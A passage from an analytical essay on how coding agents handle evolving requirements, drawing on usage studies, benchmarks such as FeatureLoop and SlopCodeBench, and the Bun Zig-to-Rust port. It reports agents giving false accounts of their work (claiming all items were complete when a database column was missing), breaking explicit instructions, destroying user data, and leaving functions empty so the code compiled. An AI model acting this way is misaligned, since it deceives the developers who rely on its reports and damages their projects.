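Detailed correction is the most common pattern in SWE-chat. It could mean either that people notice what they want when they see it or that agents get things wrong. The best evidence on this comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is by most of the same researchers as the editor study and covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. A language model picked out episodes in which the developer visibly corrected the agent, then made a second pass to remove those the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these and accepted 93%.

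The researchers sorted the episodes by what the agent had done wrong. One episode can be in more than one row:

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Gave a false account of its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misunderstood the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |
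| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% |

Most of these are plain errors by the agent. A developer who has to repeat an instruction hasn't discovered a new requirement. The same is true of a developer who asked an agent to check that every part of a task was finished and working. The agent replied that 10 out of 10 items were complete, and the developer's next message reported that the database was missing a column.

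Cases of IKIWISI are most likely to be in the second row, where the developer's request left room for interpretation. The researchers blamed an unclear instruction for 44% of these episodes. In one, a developer asked whether a page of pictures could be paginated. The agent built a page that loads more pictures as the user scrolls, and the developer asked how to get to the next page. He probably had page buttons in mind from the start, so this looks more like a tacit requirement, which people don't mention because it seems obvious, than IKIWISI. The agent could probably have settled it by asking one question.

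The study was unlikely to find many changes of mind, though, because it counts only cases where the agent failed to do what the developer had asked for or meant. If the clinic's manager gets exactly the calendar she described and then wants a different one, the study would not count it. The researchers started with a category for inconsistent instructions, but it covered just 0.11% of cases, so they merged it with the category for unclear instructions.

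The measured rate depends heavily on the definition. In sessions where developers ran the agent from a command line, the study found about 0.05 episodes per message. Roughly 70% of those sessions came from the April release of SWE-chat, in which developers pushed back in 41% of turns, about eight times as often. Part of the gap exists because one episode can include several objections and because the second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates. Changed requirements may account for some of the rest, but nobody has measured how much.

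Baumann and colleagues grouped some of the SWE-chat messages by topic, and work on user interfaces had one of the two highest pushback rates, at 74%. This fits IKIWISI ("I'll know it when I see it"), since people judge a screen by looking at it. But the rate was just as high for fixing problems with version-control records, where there is much less to see. Users may also push back more on interface work because an agent that cannot see its own screens makes more mistakes with them.

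My guess is that most detailed corrections respond to agent errors, and a smaller number reflect requirements the developer has just discovered. Researchers could test this with the conversations they already have by checking each correction against the developer's earlier messages. If she had already said the same thing, the agent made a mistake; otherwise, she may have discovered a new requirement or forgotten to mention an existing one.

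### How the problems ended

In the failure study, Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes. The other problems may also have been resolved, since developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. In 91.5% of the visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%.

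The 91.5% figure is partly a result of the study's method. The data leave out mistakes that an agent notices before the developer complains, so the study can't measure how often agents correct themselves.

In about 90% of episodes, the developer's only losses were effort and trust. Eleven of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent repeatedly changed the settings of a login system and, according to the developer, destroyed existing user data. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per message fell, but a growing share of episodes involved agents violating instructions or making false reports.

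### Interrupting the agent

Interruptions are much rarer than objections, but many of them come just as the agent finishes planning. Claude Code can write a plan before it changes any code. The step in which it finishes the plan and turns to the work makes up only 0.1% of the actions in SWE-chat, yet 14.7% of interrupted turns ended there. These developers read a short plan and redirected the agent before it had written any code, when McConnell would expect a change to take the least work. The figures don't show whether the agent had misunderstood the request or the plan had made the developer reconsider it.

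Other interruptions clearly have nothing to do with changing requirements. One developer asked an agent to update a project's introductory text file, but the agent started running installation commands instead. He stopped it and repeated his request word for word.

Baumann and colleagues compare their results with *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (McCain and others, 2026), a study Anthropic published using its own usage data. Turn lengths were broadly similar, but the agent stopped to ask questions much less often in SWE-chat. The developers in SWE-chat may therefore not be typical of Claude Code users.

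### Whose sessions these are

Everyone in these collections chose to make their sessions public, which few companies would do with their own software. About 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from Entire.io's own project. In the editor study, two thirds of the projects had a single contributor, and the median project had 15 commits spread over four days.

The user is therefore often both the client and the developer. She can read code, knows what is difficult to build, and doesn't have to reach agreement with colleagues. A clinic manager who can't program might make vaguer initial requests and notice fewer of the agent's errors. If several doctors disagreed about how long appointments should be, the requests could change much more often.

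The studies also share data, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The failure study took 5,785 of its sessions from SWE-chat and the rest from the public source that the editor study used. SWE-WhatIf also used some SWE-chat sessions.

### Turns and months

Pushback in 45.7% of turns can't be compared with requirements growth of 1% to 2% a month, so the two rates don't show whether people revise their requests more when an agent does the work. The monthly rate is the net growth in requirements divided by a baseline. The pushback rate is the number of objections divided by the number of messages, with no baseline and no fixed period. The median turn with Claude Code took about 20 seconds, so a developer could get through fifty turns in an afternoon.

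Suppose the clinic's manager has 100 requirements and sends an agent ten messages in an hour. Five messages only ask how things work, and the other five are objections. Four of the objections repeat things she had already asked for, and the fifth adds text messages to the email reminders. Her pushback rate is 50%, while the requirements have grown by 1%. If she had put all five objections into one message, her pushback rate would have been 17% (one message in six), with the same 1% growth in requirements.

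The opening message is a poor baseline for measuring creep. A session that opens with two criteria and ends with ten would show creep of 400% in an afternoon, even if the developer had known all ten at the start. To get a comparable figure, researchers would have to list what a project's owner wants on a particular date, then count what she adds, drops and changes over the following months.

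## How well coding agents cope with requirements that arrive late

Recorded sessions show what developers asked for along the way, but not whether the agent would have done better with everything in the first message. Researchers can test this by giving an agent the same job twice, once with the full requirements at the start and once with them arriving bit by bit. Two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring) made this comparison in 2026, with opposite results.

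### The same requirements, delivered in three ways

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested 12 models on FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks from 34 public software projects. In each task, a simulated user develops existing software further in two to eight stages. One of the longer tasks concerns Excalidraw, a diagram editor that runs in a web browser. The user makes six requests:

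1. Selecting a shape should bring up a "Grow" menu, with choices for adding a connected shape or converting the selected one.
2. Choosing a new shape should create it, along with an arrow attached to both shapes.
3. The arrow should find a new route when somebody drags either shape.
4. Converting a shape to another type should preserve its text, style and arrows.
5. Users should be able to add blur effects that also appear in exported images.
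6. A shape should be able to work as a mask, cutting off whatever lies above it at its outline.

At every stage, everything from the earlier stages must still work. Feng and colleagues distinguish new requests from corrections. For example, if the user has already asked for arrows to be rerouted after a drag, a report that an arrow stays in its old position is a correction.

Each model attempted each task in three ways:

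- **Everything at the start.** The agent got all the requirements at once and had one session to meet them.
- **In stages.** The agent got each request after responding to the one before. Nobody told it about faults.
- **In stages with corrections.** Automatic tests checked the software after each response. If something failed, another language model described up to two of the faults as a user would see them. The agent had at most two attempts to repair a stage before the next request arrived.

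The final requirements and tests were the same each time. A task counted as complete only if all the new features worked and the software still did what it had done before. These are the completion rates for all 12 models together and for four of them:

| Model | Everything at the start | In stages | In stages with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
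| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

Every model did better when it received the requirements in stages than when it received them all at the start, and better still when it also received corrections. After allowing for the choice of projects, the researchers estimated the gain from stages at between 6 and 19 percentage points, and the further gain from corrections at between 8 and 17.

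Results on single tasks were much less predictable. In 130 cases, a model failed a task when given the full specification but completed it when given the requirements in stages. The reverse happened in 47 cases. Some of this was luck, since each model attempted each task only once in each way. In 119 cases, a model failed a task without corrections but completed it when corrections were available. In 57 of those, it didn't receive any corrections.

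The gain also varied with the type of software. When the requests came in stages, completion rose from 50% to 83% on the seven tasks involving libraries (code for other programs to use), but only from 26% to 27% on the seven browser tasks. FeatureLoop cannot test IKIWISI, because its simulated user follows a script and never changes its mind after looking at a screen. The browser result therefore doesn't settle whether iteration helps most with software that people look at.

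### Extra turns and extra tokens

The agents working in stages also had more chances to get things right, so these results support iterative development less strongly than they appear to. On the Excalidraw task, an agent with the full specification had one session, while an agent working in stages could respond up to six times, or up to 18 times with corrections. The agent with the full specification could make any number of edits and tests in its session, but in practice an agent stops when it judges that it has finished, and a new message makes it open the code again.

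The agents working in stages also used more computing. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token:

| Average tokens used, in millions | Everything at the start | In stages | In stages with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 6.9 | 12.1 | 17.8 |
| Per completed task | 17.0 | 23.4 | 27.8 |

Adding corrections to the stages increased token use per attempt by 47.2%, to about 2.6 times the use with a full specification. For GPT-6 Astra, most of the increase over a full specification came from the stages, which raised its use from 1.6 million to 8.2 million tokens.

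Providing the full specification was therefore the least likely way to get a particular task completed, but it used the fewest tokens per completed task. A client might reasonably prefer it if they have many small jobs, can spot failures quickly and already have complete specifications. The token counts don't include the effort of writing those specifications.

FeatureLoop doesn't test an agent that gets all the requirements at the start and then as many follow-up messages as the other agents. For example, the clinic's manager could hand over all 100 requirements and then write, "Now check the reminders against the list and fix whatever is wrong." If an agent did just as well this way, the advantage of working in stages would come from the extra turns, not from learning the requirements late. The manager could also specify everything first and have the agent build in increments, by handing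 over the whole list and then asking for one part at a time, much as tools for spec-driven development divide a plan into tasks.

Without those comparisons, FeatureLoop shows that current agents are unreliable when given a long specification in a single session, but not that a user who already knows her requirements should hold some back.

### Whether the user could have written it all down

The comparison also gives the agent a document that many users could not have written. Feng and colleagues examined the 147 groups of requirements that arrive after the first request. Of these, 42 followed a direction that earlier requests supported, but the agent had enough information to build the right thing early without much risk for only 16 of them. Another 85 took a new direction or depended on new information, and the other 20 were in between.

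These labels describe what the agent could have known, which may be less than the user knew. The Excalidraw user who asks for blur in the fifth request might have wanted it from the first day. The researchers also labelled how each need could be discovered. By a count of those labels, 76 of the 147 needs could come only from the user, while somebody could have found the other 71 by thinking through the earlier requests or using the software. The 71 are closer to what people mean by emergent requirements, although the ones that need only careful thought are omissions. Coding agents drafted these labels and one of the researchers reviewed them all, but only 65 of the 147 are rated high-confidence.

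The sequence of requests is also artificial. The people who built the benchmark, with a lot of help from coding agents, combined at least two public requests into the plans of one imaginary user. The Excalidraw task combines five. In 32 of the 147 groups, the new request has little in common with the previous one except the product. One task moves from validating a web server's modules to formatting lengths of time, and nobody would discover the second need by trying out the first feature.

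FeatureLoop is therefore good evidence about how agents handle late requests, but not about why people make them. A user whose requirements really are emergent mainly needs to know how reliably an agent handles the next request.

### After the request arrives

When the newest request contained information that agents could not have had earlier, they implemented it correctly on the first response in 77.3% of cases (717 of 927). But in 76 of those 717 cases, something the user had asked for earlier wasn't working.

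Repairing a failed stage was much harder. Only 15.4% of failed stages (113 of 733) became fully correct within two attempts, and 95 of those 113 repairs came on the first attempt. This rate somewhat understates the agents' ability, because one fault can count several times. If the arrows from the second Excalidraw request never work, every later stage also fails. Nearly half of the failed stages (354) were in nine TypeScript tasks, where agents repaired only 4% of them, compared with 26% in the other tasks.

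Counting whole attempts avoids this problem. Corrections were available in 732 attempts. In 369 of them the agent never needed one, and it completed the task every time. In the other 363 it received at least one correction, and it completed the task in 100, or 28%. So once a user has to report a fault, the task will probably fail, at least if she gives up on each stage after two reports. Real users can keep reporting faults for longer, but they may not notice every fault, whereas these corrections came from the benchmark's own tests.

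Agents also broke things that had worked. Of 642 requirements that had passed and that the researchers could recheck, 73 (11.4%) later failed. GPT-6 Astra broke none of its 57, while Grok 4.6 broke 13 of its 46. In one task, Grok repaired the first stage of a chat application after a correction, then introduced an error in the second that stopped the program from running properly. It added profiles, status displays and themes over the remaining four stages but never fixed the error.

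Models with the same completion rate could need different amounts of supervision. Every model received an average of just over two new requests per task, but corrections ranged from 1.9 for Kimi K3 to 4.0 for Hy3. Feng and colleagues describe another benchmark, SWE-Together, that also counts corrections separately from new requests. Its simulated user decides when to step in based on real sessions and what the agent has done so far. This is closer to how developers behave in SWE-chat than FeatureLoop's fixed sequence is.

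The researchers also reviewed all 263 failed attempts in the version with corrections. In 75.3% of them, the agent had never tested the feature as a user would use it, or had tested a substitute. For example, an agent might test an internal function for merging data while the live service still ran the old code. At the clinic, an agent could confirm that its new function works out the right time for a reminder without checking that the system sends the email.

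Two features of the setup make comparisons between models less certain. All 12 models ran inside Claude Code, although Anthropic made none of them, and this may have suited some better than others. Hy4-Preview, which wrote the corrections, was also one of the 12 and comes from Tencent, where most of the researchers work. Neither feature affects the general pattern much, since all the models improved in stages.

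### A benchmark where the full specification won

Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When the Specification Emerges*, found that coding agents did better when they received all the requirements at the start. They had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write the software described in 20 recent machine learning papers. In one version, the agent got the whole paper in a single message. In the other, it never saw the paper and instead received about 60 requests, which began vaguely and gradually specified the same method.

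A language model then checked 371 components of the finished software against the papers. It scored each from 0 (missing) to 4 (faithful to the paper), and its scores agreed closely with those of two people on a sample. The researchers also measured reuse, the share of functions and other parts in separate modules that the rest of the program actually used. Their combined score gives the two measures equal weight:

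| | Claude Code, whole paper | Claude Code, gradual | Codex, whole paper | Codex, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (0 to 4) | 3.03 | 2.72 | 3.25 | 3.24 |
| Reuse (0 to 1) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Combined (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Giving the agent the whole paper produced a better combined score than scattered requests for 16 of the 20 papers with Claude Code and 14 of 20 with Codex. With Codex, nearly all of the difference came from reuse. It implemented the method just as faithfully from scattered requests but left more code unused. Claude Code also implemented the method less faithfully. In one case, it correctly built a three-part calculation as a separate module, but when it later assembled the final program, it bypassed that module and left out one of the three parts.

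Several differences between the studies could explain why this result is the opposite of FeatureLoop's:

- The agents had far more messages to keep track of, about 57 per paper compared with an average of 3.4 stages in FeatureLoop.
- They had less exact information. The requests stated only about two thirds of the components unambiguously, and the agent had to infer most of the others. FeatureLoop gave the same final requirements in every version.
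- Half of the combined score depends on the internal structure of the code. FeatureLoop's tests look at what the software does, so they would not notice an unused module.
- The study dates from March 2026, while the models in FeatureLoop were released or updated between July and September.

The lack of exact information is the difference that makes it hardest to tell whether timing matters. Some of the loss may have occurred because the requests were less precise than the paper, and that part would have occurred even if the agent had received all 60 requests at once. A few large stages may also help an agent focus, while dozens of small messages make it lose track, but neither study varied the number of stages for the same task.

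Yan and colleagues also tested a remedy called ProjectGuard. This tool keeps a written record of what the user has decided and where the code implements each decision, and gives the agent a summary before every request. With Claude Code, it recovered 90% of the lost faithfulness and raised the number of fully faithful components from 118 to 181. Codex had lost little faithfulness, but its reuse improved.

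This is the best experimental support so far for keeping a specification during iterative work. The record grew as requests came in, much like the documents that Parnas and Clements wanted teams to rewrite after every change, and did not have to exist before building started. The experiment doesn't show which part of the tool helped, so a plain text file that the user keeps up to date might do as well or much worse.

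### Code that becomes harder to extend

The code an agent has already written may also make a late request difficult. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 problems divided into 196 steps. At each step the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches program files. The first step covers only Python files. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, then more complicated search patterns, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes the first version around Python has to redo a lot of it later.

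None of the 15 models got through every step of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the steps. This standard is strict because tests from earlier steps still apply, so one early mistake can make every later step fail. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 28.1% of the steps when only the current step's tests counted, and at 66.8% when only tests of the core functions that the specification states or illustrates counted. GPT-5.5 is older than the two OpenAI models in FeatureLoop, so these rates may already be out of date.

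Across the models, success on the core functions fell from 64.6% at the first step to 35.5% at the last, and the average cost of a step more than doubled. Poor early decisions could explain both changes, but the later steps may also just be harder. The researchers could have tested this by giving some agents well-written code at the start of a late step and comparing the results. They chose not to replace an agent's code between steps because they wanted each agent to build on its own earlier decisions.

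Orlanski and colleagues measured the quality of the code as well. Their first measure, structural erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. They give each function a "mass":

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is roughly the number of different paths a program can take through a function. Erosion is the share of all functions' combined mass that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the clinic's software has one booking function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten small functions of 16 lines, each with a complexity of 2. The booking function has a mass of 20 × √100, or 200. The small functions each have a mass of 2 × √16, or 8, for a total of 80. Erosion is then 200 ÷ 280, or 71%.

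Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' programs and increased during 77% of the runs. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded its main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, mostly by adding near-identical branches for each new option. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code. It averaged 44% and increased in 75.5% of runs.

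In 473 public Python projects, erosion averaged 34% and verbosity 19%, and erosion increased in only 53% of the projects. The gap between these projects and the agents is large, but many of the projects have had years of maintenance, while the agents were writing new programs and were told only to solve the problem and keep track of the other software it needed. Orlanski and colleagues also report that agents' code erodes about five times as fast per step. This ratio is less informative than the averages, because a step in the benchmark is not the same amount of work as the interval between two sampled versions of a public project.

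Asking for better code improved quality but not correctness. When GPT-5.5 was told to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code, its erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of steps at which it passed all the tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Telling agents to write a plan before any code had a similar effect. Across the three models tested, the share of steps with all tests passed fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points. That is only about seven steps out of 196, so the safest conclusion is that planning did not help here. An agent that writes a plan still does not know what the next specification will ask for.

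Cleaner code did not lead to more successes over three to eight steps, which suggests that eroded code was not the main reason for the failures at later steps. Eroded code may take longer to cause failures, though, and a clinic that uses its booking system for ten years will want far more than eight changes.

### What the benchmarks agree on

In all three benchmarks, an agent could satisfy the latest request without keeping the whole program correct. In FeatureLoop, after an agent repaired one faulty requirement, another was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. In the study by Yan and colleagues, the agent that later bypassed its own module had built it correctly when asked. In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5's success rate roughly halved when the tests from earlier steps counted too.

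Two of these studies also found that an agent's own tests don't reliably show whether it has done what the user wanted. Yan and colleagues found a low correlation between the share of the agent's own tests that a program passed and the combined score they gave the program. An agent that has misunderstood a requirement will probably write tests based on the same misunderstanding. In FeatureLoop's failed attempts, the agent often tested the wrong thing, which fits this explanation.

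A clinic manager who accepts a new feature because the agent reports that all tests passed is therefore taking a considerable risk. She would do better to keep her own list of what she has asked for and retest the important items after each change.

### Added requirements and reversed ones

FeatureLoop's users only add requirements. They never, for example, ask for arrows that reroute and later decide that arrows should stay where they are. Real projects also delete and modify requirements, as happened in the Australian release, though outright reversals seem to be less common in recorded sessions with agents.

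Unlike an addition, a reversal requires the agent to find every place that relies on the old requirement. If the clinic's manager adds text messages, the code for emails can stay as it is. But if she changes reminders from 24 hours ahead to 48, the agent may have to update the email, the text message and the doctors' daily list. If it misses one, the program will be inconsistent. Tests written for the old requirement will also reject correct code.

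There is much less evidence on how agents handle reversed requirements. Yan and colleagues used some scripts in which the agent replaces part of an earlier design, but they don't report the effect separately. Feng and colleagues mention another benchmark, EvoCode-Bench, which has the right design for studying reversals because later instructions can conflict with earlier ones or replace them, and the tests keep only the requirements that are still valid.

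*SWE-Touch* (2026) tests a related situation, in which a simulated user changes the code while an agent is repairing it, in a way that conflicts with the repair, and sends a message about the change. Across nine models, this lowered the average success rate on one widely used set of tasks by 7.7 percentage points, with losses from 1.3 to 16.5 points for individual models. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the user's conflicting code was still there at the end. The task never changed, however, so the agent had to work around or undo the user's change, whereas an agent given a reversed requirement should follow the user's latest wish and undo its own earlier work.

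The order of revisions may affect an agent's code even when the final requirement is the same. *SpecPath and Specification-Path Sensitivity* (2026), a blog summary of a study by Wu and colleagues, describes agents that write correct code from one clear request but faulty code when the same requirement emerges over several messages. If that finding holds up, a manager who has changed her mind a few times could write out the final requirement and give it to the agent in a new session.

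## What the record predicts for work delegated to agents

The benchmarks test agents on a short series of requests planned in advance. Nobody has yet counted requirements changes over a whole project built by agents, so predictions have to be inferred from human projects. Four seem reasonable, but no published study makes them, and each depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

### Less time for the world to change

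A project built by an agent should meet fewer changes from outside, simply because it is over sooner. Requirements for large human projects grow by roughly 1% to 2% a month. With simple growth, that adds up as follows:

| Time from baseline to delivery | Growth at 1% a month | Growth at 2% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12% | 24% |
| 4 months | 4% | 8% |
| 11 days | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 2 days | 0.07% | 0.13% |

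Suppose a human team needs four months to build the clinic's 100 requirements. If requirements grow by 2% a month, the clinic would add eight more in that time. If an agent finishes in two days, the clinic would add 0.13 on average, or about one addition in every eight such projects.

The monthly rate also includes things people learned by doing the work, which don't depend on elapsed time in the same way. Outside events accounted for about a sixth of the cost of change on the government project, and outside events and management decisions accounted for about half the requests in the Australian release. If those shares applied here, between one and four of the clinic's eight additions would come from outside. In the two-day project, the chance of even one outside addition would be between 1 in 50 and 1 in 15.

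This assumes that outside changes arrive at a steady rate whoever does the programming, which is plausible, since the health ministry's decisions don't depend on who writes the software. But the time in which changes can arrive has to be counted until people use the software, and an agent can't do much to shorten the weeks the clinic spends approving the purchase and training the receptionists. Clients may also respond to faster work by ordering bigger systems.

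Short projects are interrupted less often, but a ministry order that arrives a month after delivery still has to be met. Software that stays in use for ten years will face just as many new laws however quickly it was built.

Researchers could test this prediction by recording the date and origin of every change in projects of similar size. The prediction would be wrong if projects finished in days had as many outside changes before delivery as projects that took months.

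### Discoveries wait until somebody looks

An agent might write the booking system overnight, but the receptionist won't notice that the column of languages is missing until she opens it in the morning. On the government project, more than half of the specification changes came up when the customer tried the finished system. In the two Japanese projects, a prototype seems to have led to earlier discoveries without reducing their number. So the longer an agent works without showing anybody the result, the more needed changes users are likely to discover all at once at delivery, when the code is already finished.

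This assumes that an agent can't do this learning for the user. But it can do some of the developers' learning, which prompted many of the Australian requests. Where developers there filed a request to drop a redundant function, an agent might drop it without filing one. Agents rarely stop to ask questions, so the client may never hear about such decisions unless the agent is required to write them down.

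Recorded sessions provide little evidence for or against this prediction, because people rarely leave agents alone for long. Baumann and colleagues found that only about one turn in a thousand lasted nearly an hour or longer.

In a better test, researchers would give the same request to two agents, one that shows the user a working version several times and one that shows her only the end result. They would then count the new requests she makes after delivery, leaving out corrections. If she made no more new requests of the agent that showed her only the end result than of the other, the prediction would be wrong.

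### Cheap to rewrite, slow to check

Agents can now do most of the rework that used to make late changes expensive. Late changes should therefore become cheaper, but by less than the agents' speed suggests, because somebody still has to check that the new behaviour is right and that everything else still works.

Suppose a late change takes ten hours by hand, seven for rewriting and three for checking. An agent that rewrites the code in minutes reduces the total to just over three hours, but even a faster agent can't save more than 70%, because the checking still takes three hours. People also request more changes when each one takes less time. If the clinic's manager now asks for four changes instead of one, checking them takes 12 hours, more than the ten hours the single change took by hand.

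Something like this happened at a software company studied by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main code.) By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had about doubled:

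| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People checked less without obvious harm, which could count against the prediction. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also estimate that AI use multiplied bug-fix pull requests per developer by 2.6 and all pull requests by 1.8, and they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

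Automated reviewers don't necessarily reduce people's work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Some of that extra work may have been worthwhile, if the tool pointed out real faults.

Agents' work needs a lot of checking. Agents in FeatureLoop sometimes broke features that had worked. In SWE-chat, an automatic scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line when agents wrote virtually all the committed code as when people wrote the code themselves. The clinic's manager would not find these vulnerabilities by trying the calendar.

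The prediction assumes that the time needed to check changes will not fall as quickly as the time needed to write them has. It would be wrong if the hours people spend accepting a late change fell as steeply as the hours spent making it, without users finding more faults afterwards. The study by He and colleagues counted reviews, not hours, so it can't settle this.

### Copying something that exists

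Specifying first worked well for human teams when somebody already knew what the software had to do, as with Ou's drawing program and the power-plant control system. Delegation to agents should also go best under that condition, and especially well when the software to be copied is already running. An agent that is unsure what the new program should do can then run the old one to find out, instead of asking a person. This assumes that people want the new program to do what the old one does.

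The most impressive example so far is the translation of Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig leaves most of the work of freeing memory to the programmer, and Jarred Sumner, who wrote Bun, was tired of the resulting crashes and leaks. Rust rules out many such mistakes before a program runs. In May 2026, agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the agents he used, so this is not an independent account.

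The agents worked from the Zig code, Bun's tests and two guides instead of a conventional specification. Reviewing agents checked that the Rust matched the Zig. The tests contain more than a million individual checks and could run unchanged on the new version because they are written in TypeScript. One guide explained how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Sumner had worked it out in about three hours of conversation with the model. The other covered how long each piece of data should stay in memory.

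He first tried the method on three files, then on all 1,448. One agent translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days. None of the translated code worked at that point, and most of the other nine days were spent fixing compiler errors and failing tests.

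Sumner still decided a good deal himself:

- to port Bun at all, and to Rust instead of C++ or a stricter style of Zig
- to translate everything at once, since an incremental port would need temporary code
- to keep the old architecture and leave improvements for later
- to change the agents' instructions when they went wrong, for example when they got code to compile by leaving functions empty
- to merge the result, after confirming that the tests were really running and comparing much of the code side by side

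Hardly any of these decisions concern what Bun should do for its users. The task was to make a faithful copy, which removed nearly all such questions, so the port provides little evidence about how agents cope with emergent requirements.

Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. The new version crashed on a stray last byte in certain text, which the old one had ignored. A placeholder value left over from the translation cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded the new limit. All the tests had passed, so their million checks did not cover everything users relied on.

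The tests also required some accidental behavior of the old version. One test gave Bun a file nested 25,000 levels deep and required an error message. The Rust version used less memory and read the file without trouble, so it failed the test. The test's title shows that the need was to avoid a crash, but the requirement written into the test was the error message.

The port also illustrates the effect of elapsed time. At 2% growth a month, a year of porting by hand would have added 24% to the requirements or forced the team to freeze them, while 11 days would add only 0.7%. But Bun (2026) announced the first stable release with the Rust code on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. Over the whole period of about three and a half months, requirements growing at the same rate would increase by about 7%. The release included a great deal of other work, so checking the port does not account for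 the whole gap, and some users had the new code by June.

One success reported by the company that sells the tool doesn't show that ports usually go well. He and colleagues also found a result that seems to point the other way. Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which contain plenty of existing behaviour. The 12% estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. However, someone adding a feature to an older repository has to preserve its existing behaviour and has nowhere to copy the new feature from. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. I therefore limit the prediction to work that copies existing behaviour. The prediction would be wrong if ports given to agents led to as many new requests and user-reported faults as new features of similar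 size.

### How developers arrange long runs

Sumner watched his agents for most of the 11 days. Other developers try to arrange the work so that nobody has to. In an earlier design from Anthropic, the user supplied a detailed specification, one agent divided it into tasks, and another built one feature at a time. A later design starts from a request of one to four sentences and uses three agents:

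1. A planner expands the request into a full product specification. Its instructions are to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake there would spread through everything built afterwards.
2. A generator builds the software in stages. Before each stage, it agrees with the evaluator on a "sprint contract", which states what will count as done and how to test it.
3. An evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would and sends back anything that fails. The contract for one stage, a level editor, had 27 criteria.

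Anthropic tried this on a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. A single agent built a program in which the game characters did not respond to the controls. When three agents did the work, one of them, the planner, expanded the request into 16 features over ten stages. The resulting game was playable, but the work cost more than 20 times as much.

When a stronger model came out, the developer dropped the stages and contracts and moved the evaluator's check to the end, but kept the planner because the generator built too little without it. This is one developer's judgement from a few runs, but if it is typical, better models need less staging and still benefit from a written specification.

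| | Planner design, Opus 4.5 | Planner design, Opus 4.6 | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where requirements come from | A short request, expanded by an agent | A short request, expanded by an agent | Existing code, tests and two guides |
| What counts as done | A contract for each stage | The planner's specification | All existing tests pass |
| When agents check the work | After each stage | After the whole build | After each piece of work |
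| When a person looks | At the end | At the end | Throughout |

Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, describes a simpler way to keep the requirements available to an agent. The agent starts each session with no memory of the last and reads three files: a plan, progress notes and a list of rules. He also mentions a system called Compound Product, in which one loop of agents reads daily reports, another writes requirements from them, and a third writes the code. If those reports cover what users do, the agents could learn some things from how the software is used without anybody typing a request.

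An evaluator can find departures from the specification but is much less likely to notice what the specification should have said. When the developer tried the finished game maker, they found that a wall in one level was too high to jump over and that nothing on the screen explained that users had to create their characters before filling a level. This fits the prediction that people don't discover such gaps until the work is delivered. In a related experiment with web pages, the evaluator's scores generally rose from one version to the next, yet the developer regularly preferred a version from the middle. This is an example of IKIWISI ("I'll know it when I see it") and a good reason to keep earlier versions.

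The planner's specification is an obvious place for a person to step in. Reading a list of 16 features takes a few minutes, and crossing one out before the agents build it takes almost no effort. The person would still need to see a working version early, to catch things nobody notices on a list.

### What time horizons leave out

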